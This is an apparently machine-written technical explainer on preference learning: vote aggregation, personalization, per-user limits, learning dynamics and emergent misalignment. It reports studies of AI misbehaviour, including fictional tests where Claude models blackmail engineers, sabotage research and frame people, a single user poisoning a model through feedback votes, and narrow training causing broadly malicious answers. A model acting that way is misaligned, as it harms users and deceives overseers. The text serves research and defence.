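Even a reward model that correctly learned how raters are split would not protect the minority. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) warn in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* that standard training amounts to a majority vote. If 60% of raters prefer the plain email, the best-fitting score gap between the two drafts is 0.41. If the reference model writes both drafts equally often and β = 0.1, the trained policy writes the plain one 98% of the time, so the other 40% of people almost never get the email they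 prefer. Noise-corrected losses can make this worse, because a dissenting fifth of raters looks the same in the data as a 20% rate of flipped labels.

### How a mild majority outvotes a strongly affected minority

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's income, their relationship with their boss or the instructions they were following.

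They prove that a standard reward model handles hidden context like a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison against the other possible answers. With unlimited data, and every pair compared equally often, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count. This happens because training adjusts each answer's score until its predicted number of wins matches its actual number. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answers that win most often get the highest scores.

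Their example is a chatbot that helps students with college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The table adds invented numbers to this example, with 80% of users well off and 20% on low incomes. Each user votes for the answer worth more to them.

| Answer | Value to the 80% | Value to the 20% | Average value | Comparisons won | Reward model's score |
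|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention the grant | 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 80% | 0.97 |
| Mentions it in one sentence | 9 | 8 | 8.8 | 50% | 0 |
| Explains it in full | 8 | 10 | 8.4 | 20% | −0.97 |

The answer with the lowest average value gets the highest score. If the reference model writes all three answers equally often and β = 0.1, the trained policy mentions the grant about once in 16,000 answers. Compared with the one-sentence answer, this gives each well-off student one more point and each low-income student eight fewer.

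Collecting more votes wouldn't help, because a vote shows which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Suppose the answer that leaves out the grant were worth 7.9 to low-income students instead of 0. Every vote would stay the same, but that answer's average value would rise to 9.6, making it the highest. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous choices like these, even with unlimited data.

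They also show that the reward model's ranking does match the average when the random variation in each answer's value from one judgement to the next is independent and follows the same distribution for every answer. Ordinary slips roughly meet this condition. Differences in income do not, because income matters a great deal for answers about grants and hardly at all for most others.

The result describes an idealised case. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of answers and keeps changing while people rate it. Real raters also choose less consistently when they care less, so their votes contain some information about how strongly they feel.

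Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, take this into account and find that some loss is still unavoidable in the worst case. They compare the best average value any policy could reach with the average value that a training method achieves. If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below

(b/2) × (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

where b measures how consistently people choose what they prefer. At b = 5, a rater picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 99.3% of the time, and the limit is about 2.5. In other words, for some populations of users, the trained policy provides only 40% of the value it could have. When b is large, the worst case for standard reward learning and DPO is at least about twice as bad as this limit, and it can be far worse once a KL limit applies. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a policy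 that no other policy would beat in a vote, and it reaches the limit. These are worst cases, so they don't predict how much a typical group of users would lose.

The most direct remedy is to record the context. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, conclude that a single policy serves different types of user best if it maximises their average reward, and that doing so requires information about the raters. They find that even a little helps.

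If nobody recorded the context, a reward model can still estimate where it matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues train one that gives each answer a mean score μ and a spread σ. The probability that answer A beats answer B is then

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large spread marks an answer that some people may value highly and others may dislike.

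They tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, in which raters had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. When they mixed the two sets without labelling which was which, the answers themselves explained only 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. They reduced this to 13% by using a version that estimates a range of possible scores for each answer, and judging the answer by the bottom of its range. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68% to 66%.

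This kind of caution suits safety better than taste, because a chatbot that always avoids whatever somebody might dislike will be bland. In the college example, this caution would rule out only the answer that leaves out the grant, since that answer's worst value is 0 and the other two tie at 8.

Repeating a question can help separate slips from stable preferences, but it can't reveal the reasons for those preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give consistent ratings, and so will one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". A developer has to ask raters for their reasons to discover that they interpret the word differently.

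### Testing on people the model has not seen

A reward model may learn its raters' habits instead of what makes an answer good. Like other shortcuts, this can go unnoticed in an ordinary held-out test. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to have the same group of people provide the training ratings and evaluate the model, since the model may have learned to exploit quirks of the labelling process. Splitting the data by person, as Verhoeven and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

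In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) showed how large this effect can be, using three datasets of language-understanding questions written by paid workers. In the smallest, which had about 5,500 questions by 84 people, telling the model who wrote each question raised its accuracy from 52% to 56%. On questions from groups of writers it had not been trained on, its accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random split of the same size.

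To check whether some writers' questions were simply harder, they moved a small share of one prolific writer's questions into the training set. In the two smaller datasets, this quickly raised accuracy on that writer's remaining questions by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that the model had needed to learn the writer's style. The effect was small in the largest dataset, which has about 400,000 examples from 380 people.

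These workers wrote whole sentences, which contain far more traces of the writer than a choice between two answers does. The corresponding test for InstructGPT found a much smaller gap. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI divided its labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth, holding out each group in turn. The reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of labellers they had trained on and 69.6% accurate for new labellers.

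A gap of about three points suggests that the reward models had mostly learned something the labellers shared. But the roughly 40 labellers had all passed the same screening test, followed the same instructions and asked questions in the same chat room, so this result shows only that the reward models generalised to similar people. Labellers whom OpenAI hired without the screening test also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, though they came from the same suppliers.

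More recent tests used more varied preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked 87 people to compare two answers to their own ChatGPT queries, one that drew on personal information about them and one that did not. Its reward model combined 12 scores, such as how relevant the personal information was, and correctly predicted 72.8% of choices by people who were not in its training data. A general-purpose language model correctly predicted 59.6% on the same pairs. The test was easier than OpenAI's in one respect, because it used only pairs on which someone had a strong preference, 291 in all.

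*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether 24 existing reward models could pick the answer that suited a particular preference, rather than one that people in general would like. The best model succeeded only 49% of the time. A reward model that does well on new raters who resemble those it was trained on can therefore still serve people with unusual tastes badly.

### Tuning a model for each person

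A developer can train a policy that depends on who is asking, instead of combining everyone's feedback into one policy. Li and colleagues do this with a *user embedding*, a short series of vectors placed before the prompt as if they were extra words. Training adjusts these vectors along with the model's weights, so the same prompt can produce a plain email for one person and a cheerful one for another.

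In one of their designs, each person's embedding is a shared embedding plus a personal offset. In another, everyone shares a small set of basic embeddings, and each person has their own mixture of them. The training loss has two parts:

α × (DPO loss with the person's embedding) + (1 − α) × (DPO loss with a generic embedding)

The second part trains a generic embedding for people who haven't given any feedback.

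The choice of design matters because each person supplies little data. The 1,500 people in PRISM gave about 46 ratings each, spread over about five conversations. An embedding of ten vectors for an 8-billion-weight Llama model contains about 41,000 numbers, or roughly 900 for each of a person's ratings. A personal offset with that many numbers can fit every rating, including mistaken ones. With a mixture of ten basic embeddings, training has to find only ten numbers for each person, and everyone's data help to determine the basic embeddings.

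A separate LoRA adapter for each person would be even more flexible, with tens of thousands of trainable numbers for every large matrix. The developer would also have to store an adapter for every user. This approach makes most sense when a person has given thousands of ratings, or when training starts from an adapter fitted to everyone's ratings and stops early.

A standard statistical approach is to trust a person's own ratings more as they accumulate. If tastes vary between people with variance T, and a single rating has noise with variance N, then a person's own average should get the weight

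T / (T + N/n)

after n ratings, with the rest going to the average for everyone. If the noise variance is ten times the variance in taste, one rating gets a weight of 9%, while 46 ratings get 82%. A single complaint should therefore change a person's general profile only slightly, unless the person says explicitly what they want.

A small embedding may be enough to capture most of people's tastes. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o suggest reasons for about 18,000 choices between chatbot answers. They grouped similar reasons and found that 21 categories, including clarity, thoroughness and humour, covered more than 89% of them. But they didn't follow individual people across many choices, so the result is only weak evidence of how many numbers it takes to describe one person.

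Another option is to learn the preferences of groups. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *COMPO*, used votes from 187 communities on the discussion site Reddit and put the community's name before each prompt. This gave them an average of about 7,300 training pairs per community, far more than any individual would supply. Adding the name raised a reward model's accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points, with the largest gains on gender, history and politics. Human judges preferred answers from policies trained with the name, and using the wrong community's name made the answers worse. None of the communities is made up of people who work for the same boss, and the approach only helps people whose community shares their tastes.

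*PRISM-X* (2026), by Kirk, Liu and colleagues, is the best test of personal tuning so far. The researchers invited participants in the original PRISM study back two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights. The researchers had trained two others on everyone's PRISM ratings, one with DPO and one with Li and colleagues' user embeddings. The fourth was an untuned Llama model with a description of the person in its prompt.

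In each of four rounds, participants wrote an opening message, chose the best of four answers, continued all four conversations and then rated them out of 100.

| Model | Chosen after the first answer | Rating compared with the ordinary model | Average length of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 | 355 characters |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | 355 characters |
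| Ordinary model | 22.0% | 0 | 306 characters |
| Description of the person in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | 262 characters |

Both fine-tuned models clearly beat the ordinary one, but personal embeddings added little to the benefit of training on everyone's ratings. The two fine-tuned models differed by 1.5 points out of 100. This difference was statistically significant for ratings, borderline for participants' first choices, and not significant for their final rankings.

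Answer length makes the comparison with the ordinary model harder to interpret. An extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. At that rate, the fine-tuned models' 49 extra characters would raise their odds by about 25%. Their odds were actually higher than the ordinary model's by 31% for the model trained on everyone's ratings and 46% for the personalised one. Length could therefore account for most of the first increase and more than half of the second. It can't easily explain the difference between the two fine-tuned models, whose first answers were equally long on average. After adjusting for length, Kirk and colleagues still found a significant advantage for the personalised model over the ordinary one.

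Fine-tuning also made the models more flattering and more likely to act like a friend, and participants rewarded both traits. Personal tuning may therefore give people more of what they like in a short test without serving them better over months of use.

The small gain from personal embeddings is more likely due to the small number of ratings per person and the tastes that most participants shared than to changing tastes. When participants saw the description of their ideal chatbot that they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still applied. The model trained on everyone's ratings could also pick up differences in taste from the kinds of questions people asked.

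Kirk and colleagues repeated the study with GPT-4o playing each participant. When these simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the four models in the same order as the real people did. But they picked the real person's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Showing them the person's actual conversations raised this to 40%. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The simulated users also ranked the first model in the list best in 45% of rounds and the last in only 7%, although the order was random. Simulated users may be good enough to compare models overall, but these were a poor test of whether a model suits a particular person.

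### Limiting one person's influence

When everyone shares one policy, people sometimes have a reason to vote dishonestly. Suppose low-income students made up 40% of the college chatbot's users. If everyone voted honestly, the answer that leaves out the grant would win 60% of its comparisons, and the one-sentence answer would win 50%. But if the low-income students pretended to prefer one sentence to a full explanation, the one-sentence answer would win 70% and come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this incentive is a known weakness of the Borda count.

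Deliberate attacks are more worrying. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a single user with no special access could change a model's behaviour for everyone by voting on its answers. The user could make the model state false facts and write less secure code without noticeably harming its general abilities. This shows that having many honest users is not enough protection by itself, but the experiments used small open models in simulated training, so the attack may not work against a company that filters its feedback.

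The simplest protection is a cap on how much feedback each person can contribute. If 100 users supply one comparison each and another supplies 900, that person accounts for 90% of the data. With a cap of ten comparisons per person, their share falls to 9%. OpenAI capped prompts in this way for InstructGPT, at 200 per user.

A cap on the number of judgements does not limit the effect of each one. Under the standard loss, the pairs that most strongly contradict the model's current ranking get the most weight, so a person who always votes against that ranking has an unusually large influence. Per-user *gradient clipping* limits this influence. At each training step, the developer calculates one gradient from each person's data and measures its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If the length exceeds a limit C, the developer shrinks the gradient to length C. With a limit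 of 1, for example, the developer divides a gradient of length 8 by 8, which leaves its direction unchanged. In a batch of 1,000 users, each person can then move the average gradient by at most about a thousandth of C.

Small pushes can still add up over many steps. *Differential privacy* limits the total effect by adding random noise during training. Its definition compares two training runs, one with a particular person's data and one without. For every possible set of results S, it requires that

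P(result in S with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S without it) + δ

and that the same holds with the two runs swapped. The number ε sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. At ε = 1, one person's data can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, ignoring δ. At ε = 8, the factor is about 3,000, which guarantees very little.

To meet the definition of differential privacy, a developer usually clips each user's gradient to a maximum length C, sums the gradients and adds random noise to every entry of the sum. If the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of C, the total length of the noise is about C times the square root of the number of trainable weights. For an adapter with 66,000 weights, that is roughly 256C. Even if all users' gradients point in the same direction, a batch needs about 256 users to match the noise in a single step.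 With 8 billion trainable weights, it would need about 89,000. Differential privacy therefore requires large batches and many users, and it is much easier to use when few weights are trainable.

The definition must also cover everything a person contributes. If it covers only single comparisons, someone who submits hundreds of them can still have a large effect. Fake accounts weaken even the stronger version, since a person with ten accounts raises the factor at ε = 1 from 2.7 to about 22,000.

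People with unusual tastes lose the most from this protection. Their feedback contradicts the model most often, so clipping shrinks it the most, and the added noise can hide a preference shared by only a small group. When only one person makes a request, the model can hardly learn from it, because the definition itself limits how much any one person can change the model. Suppose that without a user's complaint, the trained model would write a plain email to their boss 5% of the time. At ε = 1, training on the complaint could raise this to at most about 14%.

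Personal embeddings can avoid this conflict. A developer can apply strict limits when training the shared weights, then freeze those weights and fit each person's embedding to that person's feedback. A malicious or careless user would then mostly affect their own answers. Li and colleagues' method doesn't provide this separation as it stands, because it trains the embeddings and the shared weights together. A personal embedding also applies to everything its user asks for, so a complaint about emojis in emails to their boss could also remove emojis from a birthday message to their sister.

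## How one correction changes answers to other prompts

When a model is trained on a user's complaint about emojis in one email, its birthday messages, recipes and code can change too. How much each changes depends on how much it has in common with that email inside the model. Researchers can calculate this effect for a single training step. The calculation helps explain why training against a bad answer can make a good one rarer, and why training towards an answer sometimes makes that answer less likely.

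### Why similar prompts change together

To make a plain email more likely, a training step moves each weight in proportion to its effect on that email's log-probability. If the step is small, the log-probability of any other answer then changes by roughly

learning rate × (gradient for the trained answer · gradient for the other answer)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. Suppose a model had only three weights, and a developer trained it on a plain email asking for Friday off, with a learning rate of 0.1.

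| Answer | Gradient | Overlap with the trained answer | Change in log-probability | Probability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain email to the boss about Friday off | 2, 1, 0 | 5 | +0.5 | 1.65 |
| Plain email to the boss about a late report | 2, 0, 1 | 4 | +0.4 | 1.49 |
| Birthday message to a sister, without emojis | 1, 0, −1 | 2 | +0.2 | 1.22 |
| Python function | 0, 0, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

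The user wanted the change to the second email, not the one to the birthday message. But the size of each change depends only on the gradients, which contain no information about which change the user wanted.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split this effect into separate factors:

change in log-probabilities ≈ −η × A × K × G

Here η is the learning rate. G is the error on the training example, the model's predicted probabilities minus the desired ones. K measures how similar the two prompts are to the model, using the overlap between the gradients of their raw scores, which are the numbers the model computes for each token before converting them into probabilities. A accounts for that conversion, in which raising one token's probability must lower the probability of others. If the model already gives the desired token a probability of 0.99, the error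 is tiny, and training on that example barely changes the model's predictions for any prompt, however similar.

For DPO, the formula has one such term for the preferred answer and another, with the opposite sign, for the rejected one. Both shrink as the model learns to separate the two answers.

Ren and Sutherland first showed that training a network on a handwritten 4 also raised the probability it gave to "4" for images of a 9, because the two digits look alike. They then fine-tuned language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 examples each from Anthropic's human comparisons and from UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by a language model. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability of various answers to 500 of the training prompts.

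When Ren and Sutherland trained language models to imitate preferred answers, rewordings of those answers became more likely at first, then less likely as the exact training answers took up more of the probability. But the models kept growing more likely to answer one training question with the preferred answer to another. A model trained on one email asking for Friday off and another apologising for a late report could therefore apologise for a report when asked to write an email requesting a day off. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains some of the false statements models make after fine-tuning.

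Training on one answer also affected other answers with a similar style. Training on an answer written by ChatGPT strongly affected the probability of other ChatGPT answers, even when their subjects had nothing in common. If one language model writes all the corrected answers, its style may be part of what spreads to other prompts.

Calculating K in full for a large model takes a lot of computation, because K compares gradients for every possible token. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reduces the computation by considering only the first token of each answer. It uses the same formula to study over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. The formula describes only one small training step, so to apply it to a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland assume that one example's relative influence on others stays fairly stable. They checked this assumption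 in their own experiments.

### How rejecting one answer hurts another

A model gives each answer a probability proportional to e raised to the answer's raw score. This has an odd consequence when training makes an answer less likely. Suppose a model asked for an email writes one with emojis 60% of the time, a plain one 30% of the time and a rude one 10% of the time, and a rater rejects the rude one.

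A training step of size 1 against an answer lowers its score by 1 minus its probability and raises every other answer's score by that other answer's probability. A step against the rude email therefore lowers its score by 0.90, and raises the plain email's by 0.30 and the emoji email's by 0.60. The last column shows the changes if the rater rejects the emoji email instead.

| Email | Before | After rejecting the rude email | After rejecting the emoji email |
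|---|---|---|---|
| With emojis | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Plain | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Rude | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

Rejecting the rude email also made the plain one less likely, though nobody had criticised it, because the emoji email's score rose more than the plain email's. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. They prove that in a simple classifier, the most likely of the remaining answers always gains probability. The less likely the rejected answer was initially, the more probability the other answers tend to lose. In this example, rejecting the most likely email makes both alternatives more likely.

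This is another reason to use on-policy pairs. The policy might almost never write a bad answer that came from another source, so rejecting that answer mainly strengthens whatever the policy already favours. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, also traces the effect to these "easy negatives". DPO makes smaller updates on such pairs, but often not small enough.

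Training on a preference pair also pushes up the probability of the preferred answer, which can offset the squeeze, but in Ren and Sutherland's DPO experiments this didn't last. Almost every answer they tracked eventually became less likely, including the preferred answers and their rewordings, as probability moved to the tokens that were already most likely at each position. Over eight epochs, the average log-probability of a sequence of these tokens rose from −113 to −63. Such sequences aren't necessarily good answers, and a model that concentrates probability on them is more likely to repeat itself.

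They address this by fine-tuning the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before starting DPO. The rejected answers are then no longer unlikely, so lowering their probability does less damage. The table shows how often two language models, acting as judges, preferred the resulting answers to those of a model prepared in the usual way.

| Epochs of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude as judge |
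|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The extra training made the model slightly worse until DPO began. This training suits pairs in which both answers are acceptable, as they often are in chat data. Developers have good reason to avoid it when the rejected answers contain dangerous instructions.

The squeezing effect also occurs outside training on fixed sets of pairs. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. It proposes a per-token score that identifies harmful updates before the training step.

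### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO's loss can fall while both answers in a pair become less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) and show that the lost probability sometimes moves to answers with the opposite meaning.

The cause lies in how a model represents words. It stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and a token's score is the overlap between that vector and another vector representing the text so far. Suppose each vector had two numbers, the first for agreement and the second for emphasis. "No" might be (−1, 0), "Never" (−2, 1) and "Yes" (1, 0). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its representation of the text along the difference between the two, which is (1, −1). A step of size 1 then has these effects, if the token vectors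 themselves stay fixed:

| Token | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Never (rejected) | −3 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Yes | +1 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Training made "No" far more likely than "Never", as intended. But part of the difference between the two is that "Never" is more negative, so moving away from it also moved the model towards "Yes".

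Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They trained each model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, using one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 and "Yes" became much more likely. The preferred answer's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every setting. But the drop can be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes".

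Their main experiment shows the damage this can do. They tried to train two chat models to refuse dangerous requests, most of which the models already refused. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in a safety test. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to other answers, and a reward model chose between answers of the same type. For more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, so most pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. After DPO on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

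To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from their theory. For each answer, they add up the model's internal vectors at every token, giving H⁺ for the preferred answer and H⁻ for the rejected one. The score is

H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

A pair's similarity score is high when the model represents its two answers in similar ways. In tests on groups of 512 pairs, training on groups with higher scores caused a larger drop in the probability of the preferred answers. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict the size of the drop. A pair of emails that differ only in their emojis is therefore not necessarily a bad training example, although a developer should check how similarly the model represents them.

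Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding an imitation term to the DPO loss also kept refusal rates from falling, but raised them less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Discarding at least 85% of the data is acceptable when a model labels the pairs, but would waste a lot of work if people had labeled them. A separate dataset, with answers from many models and labels from human raters, caused no displacement even without filtering. Collecting more distinct answers may therefore cost less than filtering out similar ones afterwards.

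### Narrow training with broad effects

The effects of fine-tuning can spread much further than from one email to another. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues describe this result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026), and also produced the effect with reinforcement learning.

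*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) measured how training on narrow sets of bad examples changed the answers of a model with 7 billion weights to general questions. Each training run used 5,400 examples of insecure code or of subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. A language model judged 0.1% of the answers to be misaligned before training, compared with 4% after training on insecure code and between 20% and 26% after training on bad advice.

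A broad change may be easier to learn than a narrow one. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn to misbehave only within the trained subject, but that misbehaving across subjects is a more stable and more efficient solution. A model that gives bad advice on every subject doesn't have to learn which subjects to limit it to. By the same reasoning, "never use emojis" could be easier to learn than "don't use emojis when writing to this boss", although the experiments didn't test such corrections.

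The misbehaviour spreads more to prompts that resemble the harmful training prompts. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the original model's internal activations on 822 test prompts with its average activation on the harmful training prompts. The closer a test prompt was to that average, the more harmful the model's answer tended to be after training. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before training. Measuring this distance takes much less compute than K because it uses activations instead of gradients, and a developer can do it before training starts.

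The format of a training example, as well as its content, affects how the model answers other prompts, as the shared ChatGPT style did in Ren and Sutherland's experiments. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as requests for advice, without changing the meaning. This cut the rate of broad misalignment by 52.5% on average.

Most of these studies trained models to imitate harmful examples written by language models, rather than on human feedback. In the closest case, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on people's answers to chemistry questions on a question-and-answer site. One dataset used the most upvoted answer and the other used the most downvoted. Both produced broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers produced more. Since even upvoted answers had this effect, part of the damage probably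 comes from losing earlier safety training, whatever the new examples contain.

The size of the effect also depends on details such as answer length. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but this was because the two datasets had answers of different lengths. Once the lengths matched, the model could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. These experiments show that narrow training can have broad effects, but they're a poor guide to how much training on one honest complaint would change answers to other prompts.

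### Training that stays too narrow

A correction can also fail in the opposite way, by working only on prompts like the training examples. Anthropic ran into this problem while trying to stop Claude models from blackmailing engineers, sabotaging research and framing people for crimes in fictional tests. In each test, the model could achieve its assigned goal by doing something unethical.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 synthetic transcripts of very similar situations, in which the model always behaved well. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on new transcripts in which the model also explained its ethical reasoning reduced the rate to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, the rate fell to about 1%.

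But training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Such training may be harmful, because it removes a warning sign but little of the misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained partly on these cases, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on them.

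A different dataset generalized better to other prompts. In its conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice, so the model had no unethical action to take or refuse. Training on three million tokens of this data improved the test results as much as training on 85 million tokens of cases resembling the test, and the model trained on the advice conversations also did best in the audits.

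The effect depended on the answers as well as the subject of the conversations. Claude had rewritten every answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, almost as high as before any training. Careful reasons therefore seem to matter at least as much as varied situations, though Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot fully explain how the training works.

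All of these datasets were synthetic, but human feedback was a likely source of the original problem. Nearly all the feedback training for the Claude 4 models had used ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools such as email or a file system. This was enough for chat, but the good behaviour didn't carry over when the model could act for itself. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the chats modestly improved the test results, even though none of the requests needed the tools.

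These methods don't solve the wider problem. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their tests cover only a limited set of situations and that the methods may work less well as models become more capable.

### Limiting the loss of other skills

Fine-tuning can also weaken abilities unrelated to the feedback, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares how much a 3-billion-parameter model forgot when it learned mathematics, chemistry or software tool use by imitating supplied answers or by reinforcement learning on its own answers. The reward came from an automatic check of correctness, not from human feedback.

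Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while scores on six unrelated tests hardly changed. With imitation, the model reached similar results on the new task only by losing older skills, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp loss. To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues also tried training only on the model's own correct answers, and on pairs of good and bad answers written by others. The model kept most of its older skills with the first method but lost many with the second. Learning from its own answers protected the model, and having bad answers to learn from made little difference.

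On-policy training helps because it changes the policy less. Suppose a model already writes a plain email 20% of the time, in many different wordings. If training keeps those wordings in their existing proportions and removes everything else, the KL divergence from the original model is log 5, or 1.6 nats. If training makes the model always write one particular plain email that it used to write once in 10,000 attempts, the divergence is 9.2 nats, though the user is equally satisfied. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions and with a binary right-or-wrong reward, reinforcement learning ends at the successful policy closest to the original.

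The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task, averaged over the original model's answers, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment. Averaging over the fine-tuned model's answers worked nearly as well in the small experiment. Imitation could cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning if the researchers chose the correct answers closest to what the model already did. A developer who has only a user's edited email could therefore ask the model for several plain drafts and train on the ones the user accepts.

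Small or simple weight changes don't offer the same protection. In the image experiment, the size of the weight change explained at most 58% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning appeared to change few weights because a less precise number format rounded away many small changes. With more precise numbers, the sparsity disappeared and the model performed just as well, which counts against other researchers' suggestion that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes few weights. Low-rank updates aren't a reliable safeguard either. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible kind, is enough to cause broad misalignment.

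Another approach is to keep training on older material. For InstructGPT, OpenAI added a term to the reinforcement learning objective to repair losses on public language tests. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* gives the added term as

γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

where γ sets how much weight the older text gets.

Kaczér and colleagues measured how such safeguards trade off learning the training data against limiting its effect on other subjects. They compared a KL penalty with mixing in extra examples, equal to 5% of the training data, from a general set of harmless requests. They chose these examples either at random or because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the original model did. The training datasets were harmful, so bad answers in the trained subject indicate learning, and bad answers elsewhere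 indicate that the training spread too far. The table shows their results averaged over the four datasets.

| Safeguard | Misaligned answers in the trained subject | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 18.8% | 18% |
| KL penalty | 19% | 1.6% | 1% |
| Random extra examples | 36% | 2.2% | 18% |
| Selected extra examples | 36% | 1.0% | 13% |

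The KL penalty stopped most of the spread but also prevented about half the learning. Extra examples stopped about as much of the spread and barely reduced learning. The penalty did worst when the new task contradicted what the model had already learned. After training on algebra problems in which symbols such as plus and minus had swapped meanings, models solved 30% to 38% of such problems without the penalty and at most 1% with it. But on questions in Faroese, a language the model was weak in, accuracy was 45% with the penalty and 42% without. Most of these figures come from single runs.

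The penalty interfered with learning because Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the training prompts, where the model was supposed to change. A developer can instead apply it to unrelated prompts. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* reports that this produced models that gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. But according to Kaczér and colleagues, the misalignment spread again after a little more training without the penalty.

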